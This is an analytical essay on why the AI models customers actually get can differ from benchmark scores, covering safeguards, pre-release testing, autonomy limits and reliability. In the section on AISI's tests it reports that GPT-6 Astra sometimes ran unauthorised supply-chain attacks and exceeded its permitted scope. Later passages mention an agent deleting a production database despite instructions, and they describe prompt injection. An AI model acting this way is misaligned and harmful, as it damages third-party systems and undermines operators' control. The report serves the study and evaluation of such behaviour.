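Providers can also give vetted customers abilities that they withhold from everyone else. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to extend this access, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people who defend computer systems. *Path to Astra* charts cyber results with Daybreak Blue access, not with the default product. The deployed Astra could therefore score much higher for a vetted security researcher than for an ordinary subscriber on a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

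Providers can restrict only part of a skill. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users at every access level can ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searching compiled programs for them, which attackers do more often. Opus 5's score on a benchmark with both kinds of task would depend partly on the proportion of each.

Safeguards also make it hard to compare models from different companies. In OpenAI's launch post, the ExploitGym scores listed for Fable come from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 answered the requests that Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three life-science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. Each choice is defensible and disclosed by OpenAI, but someone who reads only the table would not know that the Fable scores come from different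 systems.

### What AISI's tests of Astra measured

The public version of Astra helps customers review code and fix flaws, but it refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing a program that proves a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI reports that Astra, tested without production safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, both of which require working exploits. If the refusals work as intended, the public version should score close to zero on such tasks, but OpenAI's table doesn't include a score for it.

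In at least one test, the main difference between the tested model and the one customers get was what it would refuse to do, rather than the scaffold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts had Astra look for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, using the standard Codex scaffold. Astra worked at an effort level called "Ultra", with up to 64 subagents and no help from the experts. Its first success against the browser took 29 hours, and it needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. A customer who asked for the same work would get a refusal, even with the same scaffold and budget.

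According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute also switches off some safety filters when it tests models. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in a fully simulated test, sometimes carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software the victims rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope. Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. These figures are not success rates at an assigned task, since a model that could carry out such an attack but stayed within the permitted scope would score zero.

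The figures also do not describe the public product, because AISI tested Astra before its release, with the classifiers that should block such activity switched off. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. A real user could have refused, but in the test it got an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

The models may also have behaved differently because they noticed that the environment was simulated. AISI still thinks it possible that Astra would attempt such an attack outside a simulation. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state explicitly what was permitted, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack.

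OpenAI's own test ranked the two newer models in the opposite order, so even with safeguards off, no single test can establish how often a model will exceed its instructions. OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible cyber tasks, also without production safeguards, and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a note to the system card cautioning that a lack of failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

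Another AISI test measured what the models could do when told to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With safeguards disabled, Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both took over the part of the network that AISI had set as the goal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, and Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

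A configuration error helped the models by giving them more access at the start than AISI had intended, and no security team responded to the attack. AISI still regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company said that the released model has stricter safeguards and that customers who want wider access must pass additional checks. The test may therefore understate what the model can do on such a network and greatly overstate what an ordinary customer can do with it.

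### Changes after release

A product can get worse after its developer has tested it, even if the model stays the same. In a post-mortem published in September 2025, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude to three bugs in the systems that run its models. From 5 August, one bug misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

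On 25 August, a misconfiguration caused some servers to insert stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese text in an English answer. Around the same time, a code change exposed a fault that could make the software drop the most likely next token. Anthropic said its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting. It also denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand.

A second post-mortem, in April 2026, covered changes to Claude Code. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the product seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred better results.

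On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code with the aim of clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn as well, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The ARC-AGI-3 scaffold had similarly discarded reasoning, but by design. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction for the model to write less, which harmed coding, and removed it four days later.

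None of these changes affected the API, so an evaluator who tested the same models through it that spring could have recorded a steady score while Claude Code got worse and then recovered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can also retune its safeguard classifiers at any time, so a score measured with them on may soon be out of date. Changes to safeguards can improve a product, as when OpenAI loosens restrictions that block legitimate work.

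### When the tested model is not the released one

In two well-known cases involving earlier models, customers never received the version that produced the headline score. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, within the benchmark's cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

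OpenAI confirmed that the model it released was different from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and every version it sold used less computation than o3-preview. Because both the model and the amount of computation changed, the scores do not show how much each contributed to the drop.

The other case was Meta's Llama 4, also in April 2025. Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick's second-place rank on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, as its announcement mentioned in small print. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and then added the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,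 later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results.

Llama 4's public version probably ranked lower than the experimental version because Meta had tuned the experimental one to produce answers that people prefer, not because of safeguards or a smaller budget. Voters tend to like long, friendly answers, so the public version's lower rank does not mean it was equally far behind at coding or other work with checkable results.

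### Can customers see which limits apply?

OpenAI restricts Astra mainly because attackers could use it to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and because the model could cause similar harm by taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch to hinder more legitimate work than it ultimately wants. Providers also limit models for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to make it faster and moved Fable 5 to credits because capacity was short.

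Customers often can't tell which limits affected their results, an objection these reasons do not answer. When Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 in Claude Code, the switch appeared in a separate log entry but not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A customer who got a poor answer from Opus 4.8 could easily have blamed Fable 5. The April 2026 post-mortem came seven weeks after the first change it described, and many users had spent part of that time arguing about whether Claude had got worse.

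Providers have a good reason to withhold details that could help attackers, and the system card leaves out such details about safeguards. But a provider can tell a customer that another model wrote an answer, or that the default effort has changed, without explaining how to get past a classifier. Customers can already see refusals through the API, although they may not learn what triggered them.

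Some conditions of access also make independent testing harder. Anyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. When the model came out, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because this retention would have exposed its private puzzles.

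## How much autonomy do deployed agents get, and why?

Besides the providers' safeguards, the companies that build agents and the people who use them set limits on how long an agent may run before a person steps in, which actions need approval and which tools it can use. Benchmark runs usually don't pause for a person. A coding task can take hundreds of tool calls, so an agent that had to wait for a person after every ten would finish few of these tasks alone, however good its model and scaffold.

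*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make independently of the agent's capability. Its five levels correspond to five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while a consultant gives feedback on work that the agent plans and carries out. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

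### What companies allow

The most detailed evidence about agents inside companies comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines 20 case studies with a survey of practitioners. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents could take at most ten steps before they needed a person's input, and 47% could take at most four. Parts of the study describe the first group as "fewer than 10", but the survey option was "Ten or fewer".

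Of the survey's 306 valid responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use, and only 60 of those included an answer to the question about steps. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% would be about 56% to 80% if the sample were random, but it isn't, because the researchers recruited at events for agent developers. The answers date from 2025, and some teams may have relaxed their limits since then because of newer models.

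Agents can take more steps when the survey's prototypes and research systems are included. The researchers conclude that teams tighten the limits as a system approaches deployment. But they compared different systems and did not follow the same ones over time, so the difference may instead arise because the most ambitious prototypes never reach customers.

In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent follows a workflow that its developers laid out in advance. One of these agents processes insurance claims by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifying risks. The agent works out how to complete each subtask, but their order and goals are fixed. A second model then gives each response a confidence score. Human experts review the responses with low scores and a random share of those with high scores. If a wrong answer gets through, the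 team may find out only when the insurer loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

The agent could explore without constraints in only one case. That agent migrates code between versions of Spark, a data-processing system, in a sandbox where automated tests check its changes.

### What users of coding agents allow

People who use coding agents can change the limits themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API. In Claude Code, it measured the length of each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

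The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest turns grew much longer between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It has declined somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is partly because Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

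Experienced users of Claude Code gave the agent more freedom. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experience may not explain all of this difference, because people who complete 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

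Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, while new users approve each action beforehand and so have less reason to interrupt.

Claude estimated from the context of each call that 73% of tool calls on the public API had some human involvement. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the company treats these estimates as upper bounds. However, Anthropic cannot see any review that takes place later in a customer's own systems. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

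### Why 42 minutes and five hours are not comparable

Anthropic compares these results with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile in Claude Code was about 42 minutes at the time. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, so the roughly sevenfold gap does not show how much of the model's capability the most trusting users leave unused.

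METR's five hours is human working time, while the 42 minutes is Claude's working time. A five-hour task that Claude finished in 20 minutes would count as a 20-minute turn. A faster model or subagents working in parallel would shorten the turns without reducing autonomy.

The two figures also cover different tasks. METR chooses tasks to test a model's limits, while users choose tasks they need done. Many of these take only a moment, so a 45-second turn may have ended because the work was complete. Turn length also does not measure success, so a 42-minute turn could have ended in failure. METR's agent works without a person to consult, whereas Claude Code can stop to ask a question, and timing restarts when the user replies.

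### Later data

A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted actions instead of minutes in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. Many deployed agents in the company survey had to stop at ten steps or sooner, a limit that would interrupt a good deal of ordinary work in Claude Code.

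Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with eight when the user kept control of execution. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users with expertise in the task and about five for novices. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and probably the most autonomous part.

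OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* uses a unit closer to METR's. It estimates that by May 2026, 80.6% of individual Codex users had made a request for work that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 70.2% had made one for more than an hour of work. These are shares of users, not requests, so someone who once asked for an hour's work counts the same as someone who does so every day. The estimates don't measure how often Codex succeeded at these requests.

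People still step in during longer tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI defined this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction." eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figure covers only successes, so it does not show how often an agent failed because nobody intervened.

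### Ten steps at 95%

Simple arithmetic shows why a company might stop an agent after a few steps. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the result, then the agent succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ.

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. To complete the ten-step task 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

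Now suppose that a person or a program checks each step, catches a share d of the errors, and always repairs the errors it catches. Each step then ends correctly with probability

p′ = p + (1 − p)d.

If the check catches 80% of errors, p′ is 99% and the agent succeeds about 90% of the time. The table compares this with three other arrangements for the same ten steps. Each check catches 80% of the errors or failed results it examines.

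| Arrangement | Correct result | Wrong result that nobody notices | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Check after each step that stops the agent | 60% | 7% | 34% |
| Check after each step, with repair | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| One check at the end, with repair | 92% | 8% | 0% |

A check that only stops the agent exposes most of the failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, though it does not raise the agent's success rate. Catching those failures may matter more to an insurer than a few extra correct answers.

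In this example, one check at the end works about as well as ten along the way, so the arithmetic alone does not justify frequent checks. They make sense when errors are harder to find later, when repairing the finished work would mean starting again, or when a step cannot be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A check at the end would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

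The assumption that errors are independent often fails. If some tasks are easy and others hard, errors cluster in the hard ones. Say an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets each step right 90% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 95% per step, but it completes about 67% of ten-step tasks, compared with 60% if errors were independent. In the extreme case, an agent that gets every step right on 95% of tasks and every step wrong on the others completes 95% of them.

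Agents can also recover from their own mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a test can see the test fail and fix the fault, so the formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they can correct errors this way. It also overestimates how much checks help when the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. A second call to the same model may miss an error for the same reason the first call made it, and ten such checks may catch few more errors than one.

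### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Companies would have less and less reason to limit agents if agents' reliability were improving as quickly as their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested whether it was, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the models on GAIA's 165 validation tasks and on 26 customer-service tasks from tau-bench with verified answers.

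Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and data, and made some tool calls fail. It also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency between runs, robustness to these changes, and how well confidence predicted success. The team scored safety separately so that a high average could not hide rare but serious violations.

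Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and very small on GAIA. The parts of the reliability score changed by different amounts. Recent models estimated their chances of success much more accurately and broke fewer rules, and most models handled failed tool calls well. But agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it consistently, and some still did worse when the same instruction was worded differently.

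The measure of consistency needs care. For a task that the agent solves in a share p of its runs, Rabanser and colleagues calculate

consistency = (2p − 1)²

and average this over all tasks. Consider two agents that both score 60%. One always solves the same six tasks out of ten, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task 60% of the time, so its consistency is 0.04. The first is easier to deploy, because a company can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

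But an agent that always fails also has a consistency of 1. If a new model raises the success rate on a task from 10% to 90%, consistency is 0.64 both before and after, although the user is far better off. If the rate rises only to 50%, consistency falls to zero. The number of failures can therefore drop sharply while this score grows slowly. The overall score also rewards an agent for taking the same actions in the same order each time, which matters more to an auditor than to a programmer whose tests pass either way.

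The finding is still relevant to autonomy because a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised has to know when it will fail, and on GAIA the models did not get noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. The study used one scaffold for each benchmark and did not test Claude Code or Codex, so other scaffolds could give different results. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected an error in how an earlier preprint calculated consistency, so older quotations of those figures may be wrong.

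### Why deployers restrict their agents

**Reliability** is the reason practitioners give most often. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 38% of respondents (about 11 of 29) ranked "core technical performance" as their biggest challenge, more than any other category. The category includes scalability, speed and limited computing resources as well as reliability. In interviews, teams described agents that made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, and several said they relied on expert review because they had no adequate tests for their own tasks.

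In three-quarters of the case studies, teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark, using user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions instead. This weakens the case for the limits they set on their agents' autonomy. They may be right that the agents would fail with more freedom, but few can say how often.

**Cost** is harder to assess, because the study gives little direct evidence about it. Long runs use more tokens, and Rabanser and colleagues found that token use varied widely between runs of the same task, which makes budgeting difficult. But even AISI's long cyber runs cost only around $10 on average, so an engineer who has to approve the agent's work every ten steps may well cost more than the tokens. A tight budget is therefore a better reason to cap the total length of a run than to have a person check it often.

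**Speed** matters in only some products. Of 27 respondents with deployed agents, about 15% called slow responses a critical problem, while 59% called them a marginal one. In most of the case studies, delays of minutes were acceptable because the alternative was to wait for a person to do the work. The exceptions were real-time products such as voice agents, which have to keep up with conversation. Some teams limited the number of steps to save time. In Claude Code, about 17% of user interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

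Security risks would justify strict limits even if agents never made mistakes on ordinary tasks. An agent reads web pages, emails and files, and their text enters the same context as the user's instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in that text, such as to send a confidential file to an outside address, and the model may follow it. An average success rate is a poor measure of this risk because the attacker chooses the input, and wording that works once may work on many copies of the agent.

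Limiting an agent's tools and permissions does more to stop such an attack than limiting its number of steps, which does little because one tool call can be enough to leak a file. Six of the teams interviewed allowed their agents only to read data, and three kept them in sandboxes or simulated environments. One team gave each agent the same permissions as its user, but found agents could sometimes get around them. Teams said they put correctness ahead of security, even though 69% of deployed systems in the survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Security is a strong reason to restrict agents, but apparently not the main reason for the limits in the survey.

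**Liability** gives companies a reason to keep a person in charge of important decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* recommends the lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes work where a lack of human involvement could have legal consequences. A tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that companies are liable for what their chatbots tell customers, according to a report cited by Rabanser and colleagues. If liability matters, companies would be expected to restrict agents that deal with customers more than those that serve their own staff, and the interviews suggest that they do. Yet only 17% of survey respondents ranked compliance and user trust as their main challenge. Companies also have less reason to fear liability when their agents rarely make mistakes.

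**Habit** explains some of the limits on Claude Code. By default, it asks new users for approval each time, and many keep that setting for a while. Companies also tend to build agents around their existing procedures, so a step that needed a signature before may still need one. If habit alone set the limits, people would loosen them with experience even when the model stayed the same. The rise in automatic approval fits this explanation, but it could also come from users learning which tasks they can safely hand over.

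### Unused capability or justified caution?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, when they should have jumped with each new model if capability alone set the limit. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

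The steady growth shows that something other than capability affects how long the agent works, but not that the agent would have done well with more freedom earlier. Users may switch to a new model gradually, or need weeks to find out what it can do, and either would turn a sudden gain in capability into a gradual rise in working time. The internal results show that success and autonomy rose together, but a better model could have caused both. In that case, capability would have been catching up with demand, and unused capability wouldn't be needed to explain the results.

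METR's tests partly support Anthropic's reading. They show that the model can complete some long tasks without help and that Claude Code's scaffold does not prevent it from doing so. But a 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, such as processing insurance claims.

Practitioners see the restrictions as a response to real unreliability. The Princeton results, which show inconsistent behaviour even in recent models, support this view. However, most of the teams interviewed had never measured what would happen without the restrictions, and teams that always check an agent's work have little chance to discover that they no longer need to.

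The right amount of autonomy also depends on the cost of a mistake, so both sides could be right about the model and still disagree about what to do. If a check costs $20 and lowers the chance of failure from 10% to 2%, it is worth paying for when a failure costs more than $250. It could then make sense to give the same agent full autonomy when it tidies a programmer's test files, but to check every case when it reviews insurance claims. A company may keep the check even though it knows the agent is right nine times in ten.

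An experiment would best distinguish the two readings. A company could give the same agent similar tasks, randomly assigning some to run with the usual approvals and others without them, in a sandbox where errors do no harm. Graders who did not know which runs had approvals would compare the results, including errors discovered weeks later. If the results were about equally good, the approvals were holding the agent back unnecessarily. If the unsupervised runs were much worse, the caution was justified. Repeating the test with a newer model would show whether the limits had become outdated.

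Companies could also learn from their existing logs, where the number of interventions matters less than whether each one changed a result that would otherwise have been wrong. In Claude Code, about 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone and another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves. A correction may have kept the task from failing, but missing context is more ambiguous because the user might have left out something no model could have known.

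Until someone runs such an experiment, Anthropic's reading is most convincing for coding, where tests catch many errors and version control can undo them. It is least convincing for work like the insurance claims, where a mistake may go unnoticed for months and the company can't easily find out whether the check was necessary.

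## How much of the gap comes from the tasks and the users?

A company could run an agent with full autonomy in the best available scaffold and still get much less from it than benchmark scores suggest. On 2 November 2026 SemiAnalysis published results for 20 models on GDPx, its benchmark of long professional tasks. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the models ran in their developers' own agent products where possible, with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in Antigravity. Opus 5.5 came first with 12%. In most earlier comparisons, first-party scaffolds had done about as well as evaluators' scaffolds or better, so a better scaffold would probably not have raised that score close to what these models get on older benchmarks.

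### Finding the information

SemiAnalysis wants GDPx to replace GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. *GDPval* (2025) proposes testing models directly on economically valuable work, because data on adoption and growth show the effects of AI only after a delay. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to the research institute Epoch AI, and each task ends in a document, spreadsheet or similar product. An expert compares the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate at launch, 47.6%, according to *GDPVAL* (amaarora, 2025). By April 2026, OpenAI had reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, according to LLM Reference's *GDPval*.

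SemiAnalysis objects that a GDPval prompt supplies every detail the model needs, while people at work spend much of their time finding out what they need to know. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a GDPx finance task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Gemini 4 Carbon was the only model to score above zero in finance, and every model scored zero in law.

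The 84.9% and 12% scores come from different models, fields and grading methods, so the drop between them doesn't show how much having to search for information lowers scores. On GDPval, a flawed report can win if the professional's report is worse, whereas GDPx scores work against set criteria. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that GDPx grades some fields as pass or fail and others by degree, then averages three attempts and gives all 11 fields equal weight. A score of 12% therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 finished 12% of the tasks.

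SemiAnalysis says that safeguards held back Opus 5.5 and Astra, and without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, Astra moves from third place to first. But safeguards cannot explain why scores were so low in the other eight fields. Astra averaged 9.6% over all 11. Even if it scored zero in the three excluded fields, its average in the other eight would be

9.6% × 11/8 = 13.2%.

Since Astra leads in those eight fields, no other model in the ranking averages more than 13.2% there either.

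The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Fourteen companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the GDPx tasks, and such companies benefit from showing that models still have much to learn. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only partners whose work passed its quality checks the first time. On another legal benchmark, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Astra scored 36.6%. The zeros in law therefore reflect GDPx's tasks and pass marks, and do not show that models are useless for legal work.

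Agents also score low on other tests that require them to search for information. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, agents work through thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

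*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 150 customer-service tasks at a simulated computer-parts retailer. GPT-5.2, the best model, failed about 40% of them. Weak models called tools incorrectly, for example by entering "gold" as a customer's ID when asked for customers with gold status. Strong models more often failed to infer something unstated. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved a ticket from a customer who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, but it did not conclude that the customer had something to return, and it passed over the ticket.

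Ritchie and colleagues suggest that such failures explain why companies stop their agents after a few steps. This is plausible, but the test did not vary how much the agent was told, so it cannot show how many failures came from missing information. A direct test would give an agent each task twice, once with all the facts in the prompt and once with the same facts scattered through the company's files.

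### Code that passes the tests

Even when a task is clear, an automatic grader may accept work that a user would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this for SWE-bench Verified, where a patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR found that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

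Maintainers can disagree about a good patch, so METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that METR mixed these in with the AI patches. The acceptance rate for the human patches gives a baseline. If maintainers accepted 70% of the human patches and 35% of the AI patches, for example, the adjusted rate for AI would be 35/70, or 50%. METR's estimate of one half already includes this kind of adjustment, so the maintainers' general strictness does not explain it.

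According to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the project, and sometimes for failing to fix the original problem. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

The difference looks larger when expressed as a time horizon. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* notes that the 50% horizon in METR's data falls from 50 minutes to 8 when success requires a maintainer's approval. Success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate can shorten the horizon a lot. The post also questions whether the acceptance rate has been improving at all. METR found signs that it was rising more slowly than the benchmark score, but regards this as a weaker result.

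METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. A scaffold that checked the project's style rules or had a second model review the code might reduce this loss by fixing some of the rejected patches, but the benchmark score would not show the improvement.

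METR's study covers agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. An earlier, smaller METR study, *Research Update Towards Reconciling Slowdown with Time Horizons* (2025), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). Reviewers then checked each patch for problems the tests could not detect, such as missing documentation, too few new tests, and code that was hard to read or maintain. Any one of these problems made a patch unfit to merge as it stood.

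In June 2026, the coding company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark that covers newer models. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote its grading criteria and spent over 40 hours on each task. Hyrax (2026) reports that the best model on the hardest part of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%, and concludes that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of its patches. That may be true of the hardest tasks, but it is weak evidence of how maintainers would judge the ordinary bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

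Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail. A benchmark score can therefore count patches that nobody would merge and leave out others that a maintainer would accept.

### Problems the model has seen before

A model may do well on a benchmark because it remembers the problems. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested for this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They showed models the description of a bug, without the project's code or a list of its files, and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside the benchmark.

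A model could get some of these right from clues in the description, which is presumably how it reached 53% on the other projects. The additional 23 points suggest memorization, but the models may have memorized the general layout of well-known projects rather than the benchmark's solutions. The experiment also does not show how many points memorization adds to an agent's score, because an agent with a shell can find the file by searching.

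Keeping the test problems secret solves only part of this. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now train models on tasks much like those in benchmarks, sometimes on the same software platforms. Any task precise enough to grade automatically can also be used for training. A model may then improve on unseen benchmark problems without improving as much on work that has no clear instructions or automatic check.

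### What people tell the model

A randomised study of medical advice shows how much of a model's capability can be lost when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues released *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they normally would.

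| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. On the first question, the drop was about 60 points, even though the models and the medical situations were the same.

Poor information from users explains only part of this drop. The models working alone received the full description, but participants often left out important details. Someone might mention stomach pain after a heavy meal but not where it hurts. Even so, GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about 30 points below the 94.9% average for models alone. The score fell roughly another 30 points because participants left the relevant condition out of their own answers. The models often suggested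 several conditions, and a person without medical training had to decide which one fitted.

When language models played the patients, the results were better than with real people and did not predict where real people would fail. Agent benchmarks such as tau-bench, in which a model plays the customer, could be misleading in the same way.

The participants were acting out a situation, and people actually in pain might describe theirs better or worse. The three models date from 2024 and answered questions in a chat, so the 60-point drop may not apply to newer models that ask more follow-up questions. It also may not apply to coding agents, which can read the project's files when a programmer leaves something out. The study does show that a model can score high when given complete information and still bring no measurable benefit to the people using it.

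### Testing agents in live settings

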